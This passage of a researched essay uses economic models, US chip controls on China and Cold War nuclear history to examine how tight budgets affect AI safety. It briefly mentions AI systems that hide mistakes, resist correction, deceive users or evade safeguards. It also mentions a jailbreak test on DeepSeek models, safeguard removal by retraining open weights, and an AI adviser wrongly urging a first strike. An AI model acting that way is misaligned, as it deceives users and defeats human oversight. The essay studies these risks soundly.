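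Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can gain by committing to a slower and safer programme, if its rivals believe it and slow down in response. Similarly, they suggest that a public AI project that puts safety before speed offers a safer route to AGI and may lead private competitors to be more cautious. Both ideas rely on a promise that others can trust. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, firms in this kind of model make their decisions once and for all, so the model cannot show what happens when a firm breaks such a promise.

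### Taking compute from customers

A company can free up compute for safety research by serving fewer customers instead of slowing its capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks which of these two uses the compute should come from. The model covers one regulated company that begins with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. As in Gan's model of competing companies, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed, with an assumed 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

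If the compute for safety work comes from serving customers, every new capability arrives on schedule, but people get less use out of the AI in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, each advance arrives later, which leaves more time to learn about safety but also prolongs the danger and makes customers wait longer for better systems. In Gan's baseline, moving a small share of compute from capability research to safety removes 25 percent more hazard than moving the same share from customers.

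However, taking compute for safety from capability research is not always better than taking it from customers. Once the company has finished developing its AI, it no longer needs compute for capability research. If all of that compute could serve customers immediately, they would lose a great deal from each month of delay, so it would be better to take the safety compute from them during development. If customers could use less than about 64 percent of the company's compute at that point, they would lose less from delay, and some of the safety compute should come from capability research as well.

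The risk falls from 75 to 51 percent when customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months and the company's spending on safety, relative to its spending on customers, is highest early on. If the risk at full speed is only 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Early safety spending works better because knowledge about safety protects the company at every later stage.

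Halving the share of compute used for capability research delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months, because the company's stock of chips doubles every six months and later research is much faster. A budget growing this quickly leaves more room for safety than a fixed one. However, a rival could use those four months to catch up, and Gan's model represents rivals only as a deadline, without letting them react. A company that serves fewer customers also loses revenue that it may need to buy its next chips.

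### How cheaper safety can lead to more risk

With better safety techniques, a limited budget buys more protection. Developers may respond by taking more risk, which is known as risk compensation. A cyclist who rides faster because of a helmet gives up some of its protection, and a company under pressure from competitors has a stronger motive to do the same. Gan's racing companies sped up in this way when they had to devote a larger share of their compute to safety.

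*Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*, a 2022 paper by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues, models how AI developers trade safety against performance. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of the model with Trager's help, describes the tradeoff as a curve showing the best performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough in safety research shifts the curve, so an AI with the same performance is safer. But a developer can also move along the new curve to a more powerful and riskier AI, and competition can push developers to trade the whole safety gain for performance.

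Jensen and colleagues' formulas give a rough sense of the size of the effect. In the earlier example of two developers with odds of 4 to 1, the risk of disaster is 36 percent. If a breakthrough doubled A, their productivity in safety work, and neither changed its spending, the odds would double to 8 to 1 and the risk would fall to 21 percent. In equilibrium, the risk falls only to 25 percent when θ is 0.5, and to 28 percent when θ is 1.5. In the latter case, each developer buys 50 percent more compute for performance and 14 percent less for safety, which cancels half of the benefit.

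Risk compensation stops when developers cannot easily improve performance any further, a limit Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. Developers who care little about safety may already be at this boundary, in which case any safety improvement lowers the risk. Those who care somewhat more hold back some performance, and a small safety improvement may encourage them to use it. For them, only an improvement large enough to bring them to the boundary is certain to lower the risk. In rare cases a safety improvement can even raise the total risk, but this depends on restrictive assumptions about what determines the winner, and Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice.

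A developer at a compute cap can still move chips from safety to performance, so the cap alone does not create a performance boundary. If both developers in the example are held to the total compute they bought before the breakthrough, the risk at θ = 1.5 is still 28 percent. To prevent risk compensation, a rule would have to limit performance directly or protect the share of compute that goes to safety.

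The same problem can arise between states. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if rival states were not already deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer. Governments that had considered a weapon too dangerous to use might field it once it became safer.

### What researchers would have to measure

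Researchers would need to know α, β and θ to predict the effect of a smaller budget from Jensen and colleagues' model. The evidence is best for the link between compute and performance. Many experiments have found that neural networks' performance improves with compute according to a power law, the form that the model assumes. But β also determines how much extra compute improves a developer's chance of winning, which test scores don't measure. A small gain on a benchmark could decide a race if customers or armies want only the best system, but could hardly matter otherwise.

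Much less is known about α. Jensen and colleagues cite two language-model studies, from 2021 and 2022, in which results on some safety tests also followed a power law. In one of them, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that models trained to be helpful and models trained also to be harmless improved similarly as they got larger. If that held for serious dangers too, it would be some evidence against the idea that performance always improves faster than safety. But Bai and colleagues compared models by size rather than compute, and refusing a harmful request is very different from staying under human control.

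Newer work has not filled this gap. Gan's November 2026 paper on compute allocation has to assume how safety research responds to extra chips. In its baseline, half of the usual learning about safety needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Returns this weak would correspond to a low α and strengthen the case for making compute more expensive. If safety research instead makes good use of extra chips, a tighter budget is more likely to backfire.

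θ is the hardest value to establish because it concerns systems more powerful than any researchers can test today. It may also change as AI advances. Safety and performance could improve together while customers mainly want reliable products, then stop doing so once an AI is capable enough to hide its mistakes or resist correction.

Researchers could avoid estimating the three numbers separately, because the effect of a uniform change in budget depends only on whether α is larger than θβ. A company could train two systems, giving the second twice as much compute for both performance and safety, and compare how safe they are. But the model is about the odds of a disaster, which nobody can observe in advance, so the experiment would have to compare how often each system fails in lesser ways, such as by deceiving its users or evading its safeguards.

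## What a rival with fewer resources does

Great powers are rarely evenly matched, and one may deliberately restrict the other's access to chips, money or expertise. The weaker side might then give up, continue carefully or cut corners to stay in the race, depending on how far behind it is and how much it fears losing.

### When a laggard cuts corners

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that compete to be the first to use a dangerous technology successfully. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has the same fixed chance of rising by one level. Each state sees both levels, then either waits or deploys a version of the technology no more advanced than its knowledge allows. The attempt may win the race, cause a disaster, or fail harmlessly and let the race continue.

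More advanced versions are more likely to win, but states understand older versions better. A state at level 2 can therefore deploy the level-1 version fairly safely, while a state at level 1 has no older version to deploy. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can win without risk. Waiting until level 3 would keep both states safe, but each fears that the other will reach it first. The winner gets a payoff of 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity. A disaster gives both −1.

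Suppose both states are at level 2 and plan to wait. Each has an even chance of winning, so each has an expected payoff of −e/2. If one of them tries the level-1 version once, the attempt ends the race with probability p and spares that state the expected loss of e/2. But p includes a probability δ of disaster, which has a payoff of −1. The attempt is worthwhile if pe/2 is greater than δ.

Stafford and colleagues prove that when pe is at most 2δ, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, and there is no risk. Between 2δ and a second, higher threshold, a race between evenly matched rivals is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. Above the second threshold, the laggard starts to deploy too, and the race with a clear leader becomes more dangerous. The proof applies to the least dangerous equilibrium and assumes that the cautious option is very safe and the reckless one moderately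 dangerous.

In one example, a state has a 1 percent chance of advancing in each period, and deploying the most advanced version it can build causes a disaster 11 percent of the time. Suppose that deploying the level-1 version ends the race 13 percent of the time, whichever state does it. A state at level 2 that deploys this version has a 12 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, while the laggard, at level 1, has a 2 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. With these values, the model gives the following risks of disaster over the whole race.

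| Enmity | One state a level behind | Both states at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.17 | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 7.2% |

At an enmity of 0.9, a laggard that waits expects a payoff of −0.88, because the leader will probably win. A disaster would leave it only 0.12 worse off, while a victory would leave it 0.88 better off. Each attempt therefore lowers its expected payoff by about 0.013 through the added risk of disaster (11 percent of 0.12) and raises it by about 0.018 through the chance of victory (2 percent of 0.88), so it gambles. If the chance of victory were only 0.5 percent, the gain would be about 0.004, and the laggard would hold back. A laggard with almost no chance of winning gives up, however hostile it is.

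In this example, a close race at moderate enmity adds far less risk than a desperate laggard does. At an enmity of 0.17, a leader can wait if it is ahead but not if its rival is level with it. From about 0.18 to 0.86, the leader deploys the safer version whether or not the laggard has caught up, and the risk is almost the same in both cases. Other values could widen the difference.

### What holding a rival back would do

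Restricting a hostile rival can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on where the rival starts. The worst policy towards a very hostile rival leaves it behind but still able to win. In the example, pushing a rival that was level one step behind raises the risk from 7 to 44 percent. If the rival was already one step behind, cutting its chance of success per attempt from 2 to 0.5 percent lowers the risk from 44 to about 8 percent.

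Stafford and colleagues suggest that when a hostile laggard is ready to gamble, other countries could make the world safer by helping it catch up or by helping the leader get further ahead. But they warn against treating this as a general rule. In their model, more enmity never lowers the risk, and they think it may work better to reduce enmity or to dissuade both sides from deploying.

The model does not directly represent a chip limit, because both states learn at the same fixed rate and research costs nothing. Stafford and colleagues note that if competing became expensive enough, a state might deploy early just to end the race. They expect this to be rare, since a state under that much strain can usually look for advantage elsewhere.

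The table is also based on the assumption that a disaster is equally bad whichever version causes it. That may be wrong for AI, because a system trained on far fewer chips might not be able to do as much damage. If so, restricting a laggard is safer than the table suggests.

### American limits on chips for China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These controls act somewhat like a spending cap imposed on Chinese companies, which have money for more chips than they can legally buy. The United States has switched between tightening and loosening the rules several times.

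In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its limits on chip sales to China. Under the new rule (Federal Register, 2026), officials review applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming they will refuse. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must check each shipment. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits (The Indian Express, *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*).

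In November the department tightened its export controls again. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres, and BIS (2026), the bureau that runs the controls, presented its new rule as a way to stop these companies getting around the limits on physical shipments. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to American-owned companies, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them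 on.

China's government caused part of the shortage. It has restricted imports of the H200 to encourage companies to use Chinese processors, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

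### The size of the compute gap

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates, partly from satellite images, that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has as much computing power as 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. A larger site at Ulanqab, possibly used by ByteDance, has the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). That is about 11 percent of the 1.1 million that Epoch AI projected for Colossus 2.

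Chips limit Chinese computing more than electricity does. Xataka cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, so a data centre using Huawei's chips would do about 40 percent as much computing as one using Nvidia's on the same power supply. Huawei also cannot make enough chips, chiefly because it lacks the fast memory they need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind in 2026, and expects that to fall to 11 times by 2028. But Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period.

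A single site can be a poor guide to a country's computing capacity, because the country may spread its chips over many sites. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecasts 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The total includes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have added about 13 percent to the 2026 figure. The 2027 forecast predates the November rule and includes 2.8 million H100-equivalents of rented capacity, so strict enforcement of the rule could remove much of the expected growth.

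The gap between the two countries' AI models is much smaller. The same study estimates that the United States has 16 times as much compute for training but that its best models are only about six and a half months ahead. The compute advantage alone would imply a lead of about 13 months, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). The institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. China has denied accusations that its companies do this aggressively to American models. On these estimates, China is short of chips but not far behind, and the theoretical model predicts that a sufficiently hostile laggard in that position will gamble.

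### How Chinese developers have adapted

Chinese companies have tried to get more out of each chip and to replace the chips they cannot buy. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes growing use of models that need less computing power, and finds that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. Huawei compensates for weaker processors by linking large numbers of them into a single system (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei's Ascend and Kunpeng progress*). DeepSeek reportedly plans to fill a one-gigawatt data centre with Huawei chips (The Next Web, *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*).

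AI data centers are easier to build than to fill with chips. The most advanced production line at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is running at more than 93 percent of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. Some developers may also have used forbidden chips. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting they were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

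Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone can run a copy. This suits a company short of chips, because other people supply the computing power to run the model. It also makes some safety measures harder, because the developer cannot withdraw a copy or watch how people use it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. But a shortage of chips is only one possible motive. Meta published the weights of its Llama models while it had far more chips than any Chinese developer. Open release also attracts users to a company less well known abroad.

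### Whether scarcity has changed safety work

Developers rarely disclose how they divide their compute, so the evidence that a chip shortage reduces safety work is indirect. Some companies have been open about the shortage itself. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. After releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to keep enough compute for existing ones, Tom's Hardware reports. Moonshot thus gave up new customers, at least at first, which is one way a company can free up compute in Gan's model, but this does not show that it spared safety research.

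US government tests have found weaker safeguards in at least one Chinese developer's models than in American ones. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek's models with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. The Commerce Department also enforces the chip controls, so the center is not a neutral judge, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason alone.

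A shortage of chips could have caused this result if DeepSeek had cut its safety training to save compute. But teaching a model to refuse harmful requests usually takes only a small part of its training compute. DeepSeek may instead have given the work a low priority because it was a young company in a hurry to release its models.

The American and British governments' joint assessment of Kimi K3 found the model well below the latest American ones in cyber capabilities, Heffernan reports. This does not settle the matter either, because it measures what the model can do, not how well Moonshot protects it from misuse. If anything, a weaker model poses less danger of cyber misuse, even with poor safeguards.

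Comparing companies helps separate the effects of scarcity from those of company culture. Independent experts graded eight developers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai received grades in the D range, but Meta and xAI received similar grades despite having access to enormous numbers of American chips. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored higher, though none above a C+. A lack of chips cannot explain the low grades of Meta and xAI, so it may not be the main explanation for those of the Chinese companies. Companies also get credit in the index for publishing safety policies, which takes staff and willingness but hardly any compute.

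Regulation affects which risks companies work on. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to assess its security. Much of this assessment concerns what the models say, including about politics. A company with few testers has good reason to focus on the tests it must pass before launch. Even if it has plenty of chips, it may then neglect dangers such as models helping with cyberattacks or escaping human control. Some Chinese institutions do work on these dangers. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing them in July 2025.

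The November rule offers a better test because Chinese developers that relied on rented foreign chips will lose more compute than those with their own, while all remain under the same Chinese regulations. If the renters' safeguards weaken relative to the other developers' over the next year, scarcity would be a likely cause. There is currently much stronger evidence that some Chinese developers have weak safeguards than that American chip controls weakened them.

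### A longer lead or a less desperate rival

The safety argument for the controls is that a developer with a longer lead has more time to be careful or pause before a rival catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead. Gan calculated that halving capability research would delay a company by four months, which is less than the estimated American lead of six and a half months.

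Selling China more chips could shorten the American lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. ChinaTalk's *Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes a proposal by Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, to cap China's total AI compute at 10 percent of American capacity. The cap would rise with American investment, so China could keep buying chips without closing the gap.

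A lead makes AI safer only if somebody uses it for safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete mainly with each other, so DeepSeek's shortage of chips doesn't allow any of them to slow down. The government would have to slow them all down, and the Trump administration has invoked the race with China as a reason to speed them up. BIS justifies the November rule on grounds of national security and American leadership, not the time it might gain for safety research.

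The opposing argument, that pressure makes the trailing country take more risks, also lacks direct evidence. Rendall and colleagues found that China does not obviously behave as if it were racing to superintelligence. If its leaders consider an American victory much less bad than a disaster, the model predicts they will hold back even when behind. In that case, a chip shortage may slow China without making it reckless.

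Enmity can change, however, and the controls may increase it. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump praised their countries' relationship days after Washington had tightened the controls, but analysts expected Beijing to answer further restrictions with its own, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Stafford and colleagues hold enmity fixed, so they cannot use their model to compare the harm from added enmity with the benefit of a longer lead. In the earlier example, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.9 would do more harm than any change in the gap would at an enmity of 0.5.

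A leader can also bargain with its advantage. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without an outside enforcer because each side loses something by breaking it. The United States could attach similar conditions to its chips. So far, the conditions for selling H200s to China cover the supply of chips to American customers, the chips' performance and who may use them, but they do not require buyers to test the safety of the AI they train on them.

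## When a tight budget leads to cheaper and more dangerous weapons

A state that runs short of money can keep its aims and switch to a cheaper way of reaching them, which economists call substitution. If the cheaper way is riskier, the tighter budget lowers spending but raises danger. Substitution differs from cutting corners on safety, because a state may build the cheaper weapon as carefully as it can and still be in more danger than before.

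Suppose a state wants ten units of protection against attack. A safer unit costs $5 billion a year and adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of disaster. A cheaper unit costs $2 billion and adds 0.5 points. With a budget of $50 billion, the state can buy ten safer units, at a risk of 1 percent. With $35 billion, it can reach ten units by buying five of each, but the risk rises to 3 percent. With $20 billion, it must buy ten cheaper units, and the risk is 5 percent. After the first cut, the state could instead have accepted less protection and bought seven safer units for $35 billion, at a risk of only 0.7 percent. In this invented example, a smaller budget raises the risk of disaster only if the state buys cheaper units to maintain its protection.

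### Eisenhower's New Look

President Dwight Eisenhower took office in January 1953, during the Korean War, and the federal government ran a deficit of $9.4 billion that fiscal year. In October he approved NSC 162/2, a secret paper in which the National Security Council (1953) called for enough strength to deter the Soviet Union "at the lowest feasible cost". The council emphasized massive retaliation and decided that in a war the United States would consider nuclear weapons as available for use as other munitions. Walter Bedell Smith told Eisenhower in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President* that the State and Defense Departments soon disagreed about what the provision on nuclear weapons meant.

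The United States could have afforded to spend more. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 165th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records an argument about defence spending three weeks before Eisenhower approved the paper. The treasury secretary, George Humphrey, said either the Soviet threat or the strain on the economy could destroy the country in the long run, and the military should be "so damned dollar conscious that it hurts". Eisenhower believed Americans would make sacrifices for two or three years but not indefinitely. The defence secretary, Charles Wilson, replied that living standards had never been higher and the country could spend more on defence without radically changing its way of life.

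The plan to rely on nuclear weapons took shape as officials looked for savings. According to Watson's (1998) official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1953-1954*, Wilson proposed a military budget of $43 billion on 13 October, against a target of $40 billion. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the chiefs could not conscientiously recommend smaller forces under existing conditions. He suggested that they might find a way if the council let them assume that the United States would use nuclear weapons immediately in any war. Three days later Wilson gave the chiefs roughly that assumption and told them to plan for between 2.5 and 3 million people in uniform, down from about 3.5 million.

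Watson's figures show how the forces changed.

| | Personnel, December 1952 | Personnel, June 1956 | Spending, fiscal 1953 | Spending, fiscal 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,534,000 | 1,026,000 | $16.6 billion | $8.7 billion |
| Navy and Marine Corps | 1,044,000 | 871,000 | $11.6 billion | $9.7 billion |
| Air Force | 978,000 | 910,000 | $15.2 billion | $16.7 billion |
| Total, including shared costs | 3,555,000 | 2,806,000 | $43.9 billion | $35.8 billion |

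The Air Force also cut personnel, but its combat wings rose from 83 to 118. Some of the Army's decline would have happened under any president, because the fighting in Korea stopped in July 1953. The table also overstates the savings from nuclear weapons, because the separate atomic energy budget covered the cost of making warheads.

The U.S. nuclear stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to about 18,600 in 1960, according to declassified government figures. A tight budget cannot explain all of that growth. Eisenhower's predecessor, Harry Truman, had already approved many of the plants that made the nuclear material. The stockpile also kept growing under larger budgets in the 1960s, reaching more than 31,000 warheads after President John F. Kennedy had raised spending on conventional forces.

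The budget had a clearer effect on what the United States could do without nuclear weapons. Its commitments grew in 1954, when it joined a defence pact for Southeast Asia, but by March 1955 it had not created the mobile reserve that the New Look was supposed to include. The Navy chose to cut its landing ships, so by 1956 it would be able to carry one and a third divisions instead of two. The Air Force cut its goal for troop-carrier wings from 17 to 11. A president with fewer troops to send is more likely to have to choose between giving way and using nuclear weapons. The council had warned in NSC 162/2 that a local conflict could grow into general war if either side misjudged the other's reaction.

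General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, also objected that the forces were too small to support American diplomacy and that complex new weapons would need more people, not fewer. He later told Congress that the planned force levels had followed from fixed ceilings on manpower and money. Watson is more cautious about the role of the budget and points out that the New Look also had military purposes, such as better air defence and more mobile forces. Even so, the chiefs had found no reason to recommend smaller forces until the council asked for a cheaper plan.

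### Advance authority to use nuclear weapons

Eisenhower also allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him first, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). In late 1956 he authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against attacking bombers. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and, in late 1959, instructions for the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. In an emergency, they could act if the president could not decide in time, for instance because an attack on Washington had killed him.

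The instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on major American forces overseas, according to William Burr (2001), who edited a later release of the documents. If Soviet-led armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear ones. He might have faced that decision sooner if he expected fewer reinforcements.

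Eisenhower tried to limit the risk. He tightened the wording several times, objected in 1958 to a draft that seemed to give authority to local commanders, and insisted that only six or seven top commanders read the instructions. These commanders' authority lasted only until they could reach the president or a successor. A February 1957 draft also allowed them to use only the necessary size and number of weapons, and only against necessary military targets, according to The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*.

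According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eisenhower nevertheless knew that somebody further down the chain of command might do something foolish. Stafford and colleagues treat his decision as a tradeoff between military capability and safety. They infer that he wanted to improve the chances of winning a war rather than preventing one, because an order the Soviet Union did not know about could not deter it.

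Fear of running out of time explains the advance authority better than lack of money does. A surprise attack could have killed the president however large the Army was. Kennedy enlarged the Army but left Eisenhower's instructions in force, although his adviser McGeorge Bundy had warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate who could not reach him might start a nuclear war. The instructions still applied during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Air Force blundered by test-firing a long-range missile. A few months later, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in 1964 he recommended that President Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version that was basically the same.

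### Whether cheap deterrence kept the peace

Defenders of the New Look can point out that Eisenhower cut military spending by almost a fifth and that the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war. In NSC 162/2, the council listed the American ability to retaliate massively among the reasons a deliberate Soviet attack was unlikely. Burr adds that Eisenhower could tolerate the risks of advance authority because he did not expect Soviet leaders to choose their own destruction. In the summer of 1958, Eisenhower also ordered his commanders not to use nuclear weapons against China if it blockaded the Taiwan Strait, according to The New York Sun.

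But a few years of peace are weak evidence of the size of the risk. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 percent a year, the United States would still have had a 92 percent chance of avoiding one during Eisenhower's eight years in office. At 5 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one would have been 66 percent.

Near misses are better evidence of the danger. In January 1961, four days after Eisenhower left office, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. A government engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding. A larger army would also have had accidents, but none could have destroyed a city.

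The effect on escalation is harder to judge. With more conventional forces in the 1950s, the United States would have had less reason to use nuclear weapons early in a war. But it might also have been more willing to fight a conventional war, which could have turned nuclear later. Historians have no way to test which effect would have been stronger.

### The reactors at Windscale

Britain made a similar switch in April 1957, when its government announced that it would end conscription and cut the armed forces from about 690,000 people to 375,000 by the end of 1962, while relying more on nuclear weapons. It wanted a hydrogen bomb, and some of the material came from two reactors at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England. Engineers had designed the reactors for a simpler job. *Windscale 1957: Anatomy of a Nuclear Accident* (1992), by Lorna Arnold, the historian of the UK Atomic Energy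 Authority, traces the decisions that led to a fire there in October 1957.

The earliest decision was to cool the reactors with air. In 1947 Britain wanted plutonium for an atomic bomb quickly, and a 1946 American law had cut it off from US help. The American reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, used river water for cooling. If the water supply failed, the nuclear reaction would speed up, so a reactor of that type needed a remote site, which was hard to find in Britain. A closed circuit of pressurised gas would have taken longer to develop, so the engineers chose to blow air through the core and out of a tall chimney. This removed the risk of losing cooling water, but the air would feed any fire in the core, and the chimney could release radioactive material over the countryside.

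The physicist John Cockcroft insisted on filters at the top of the chimneys. Critics mocked them as an expensive delay and called them "Cockcroft's Follies", according to Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl*. The programme installed the filters anyway, paying for some protection despite being in a hurry.

In the mid-1950s the engineers began loading cartridges of lithium-magnesium alloy, which burns easily, into the reactors alongside the uranium. They used the lithium to make tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that a hydrogen bomb programme needs. Because the lithium absorbed neutrons, they also used slightly enriched uranium to keep the reaction going. Later cartridges held more alloy inside less aluminium.

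The reactors also had to keep producing plutonium, and the government wanted to test a hydrogen bomb before an international ban could prevent it. The production schedule conflicted with necessary maintenance. Energy from neutrons gradually built up in the graphite that made up most of the core, and operators had to release it from time to time by heating the reactor. Each release interrupted production, and by 1957 managers had lengthened the intervals between releases.

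The staff were also stretched. In March 1957 the government tripled its target for nuclear power stations, and the Atomic Energy Authority had to support that programme along with the bomb. After the fire, a committee under the industrialist Alexander Fleck found that the authority had too few qualified people and that their responsibilities were unclear. The operators had no detailed manual for releasing the stored energy, and their temperature gauges were positioned for normal running, not for this procedure.

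### The fire and its effects

The operators began a release on 7 October 1957. The next morning they thought it was dying away, so they heated the core again. By 10 October the uranium was on fire. They tried carbon dioxide, which failed, and then water, which could have caused an explosion. The fire went out on 11 October, after they also shut off the air.

A committee under William Penney, who had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb, interviewed 37 people and wrote the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told the House of Commons that it delivered its findings on 28 October, eleven days after starting work (Hansard, 1957). The committee blamed the second heating, which it thought had burst a can of uranium. It thought the fire could also have started in a lithium-magnesium cartridge, used to make material for the hydrogen bomb, but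 considered this less likely. The cartridges may therefore have made the reactor more dangerous without starting this fire.

According to EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*, the authorities destroyed milk from 200 square miles of countryside but did not evacuate anyone. The main concern was iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland. Early estimates put the release at about 740 terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity. In 2007 John Garland and Richard Wakeford raised the figure to about 1,800, with a range from 900 to 3,700. The 1986 Chernobyl accident released roughly a thousand times their central estimate. Countryfile credits Cockcroft's filters with trapping about 90 percent of the escaping radioactive material, although such filters catch particles better than vapours like iodine.

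Estimates of the deaths have also changed. In 1983 Britain's radiation protection board put the eventual number at about 20, then raised it to just over 30 when it included polonium, which the reactors had been making for bomb triggers. A later estimate is about 100 deaths and 90 non-fatal cancers, though studies of actual cancer cases suggest a lower toll, according to *Windscale fire*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. Researchers calculate such totals by multiplying very small individual risks by a large population, so they cannot identify the people who died.

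### Money, time and secrecy

Lack of money mattered at Windscale because Britain had no spare reactors. In the 1950s the United States built five heavy-water reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, that could make both plutonium and tritium. Britain instead gave the extra work to two reactors that were already short of staff and had little margin for error.

Yet the richer American programme had released far more iodine when it was in a hurry. Hanford's plants released about 27,000 terabecquerels, mostly between 1944 and 1947, which is about 15 times the central estimate for Windscale. The operators had dissolved spent fuel to extract plutonium before most of its iodine had decayed. Hanford had plenty of money and a remote site, but its wartime managers wanted plutonium as soon as possible. Haste is also the best single explanation for Windscale, since deadlines influenced the choice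 of air cooling, the changes to the cartridges and the delays to maintenance. More money would have helped mainly by letting Britain build a suitable reactor early enough.

Secrecy played a smaller part in the fire. The American law of 1946 limited what British engineers could learn from the United States' years of experience with graphite reactors. Secrecy did more harm afterwards, by keeping other engineers and the public from learning what had gone wrong. Macmillan published a shorter account and withheld Penney's report, partly because he feared it would endanger his attempt to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States. When a member of parliament asked in 1986 when the full report had appeared, the minister cited two government papers instead (Hansard, 1986). Penney's report became public in 1988.

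### Cheaper substitutes in AI

A government could repeat the New Look with AI if it replaced soldiers or analysts with automated systems to save money but kept the same military commitments. It might then let those systems act without human approval because an enemy could strike too quickly for people to approve a response. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes an AI adviser that wrongly concludes from intelligence data that an attack is imminent and recommends striking first. McNamara worried that a human commander might misread an accidental explosion in the same way. The closest parallel to Windscale would be a company that adapted an old model for a dangerous task under a deadline because it could not afford to build and test a new one.

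Two cases cannot show how often a resource limit has this effect. Windscale is well known because it caught fire, while a state that dropped a dangerous project for lack of money would leave historians much less to write about.

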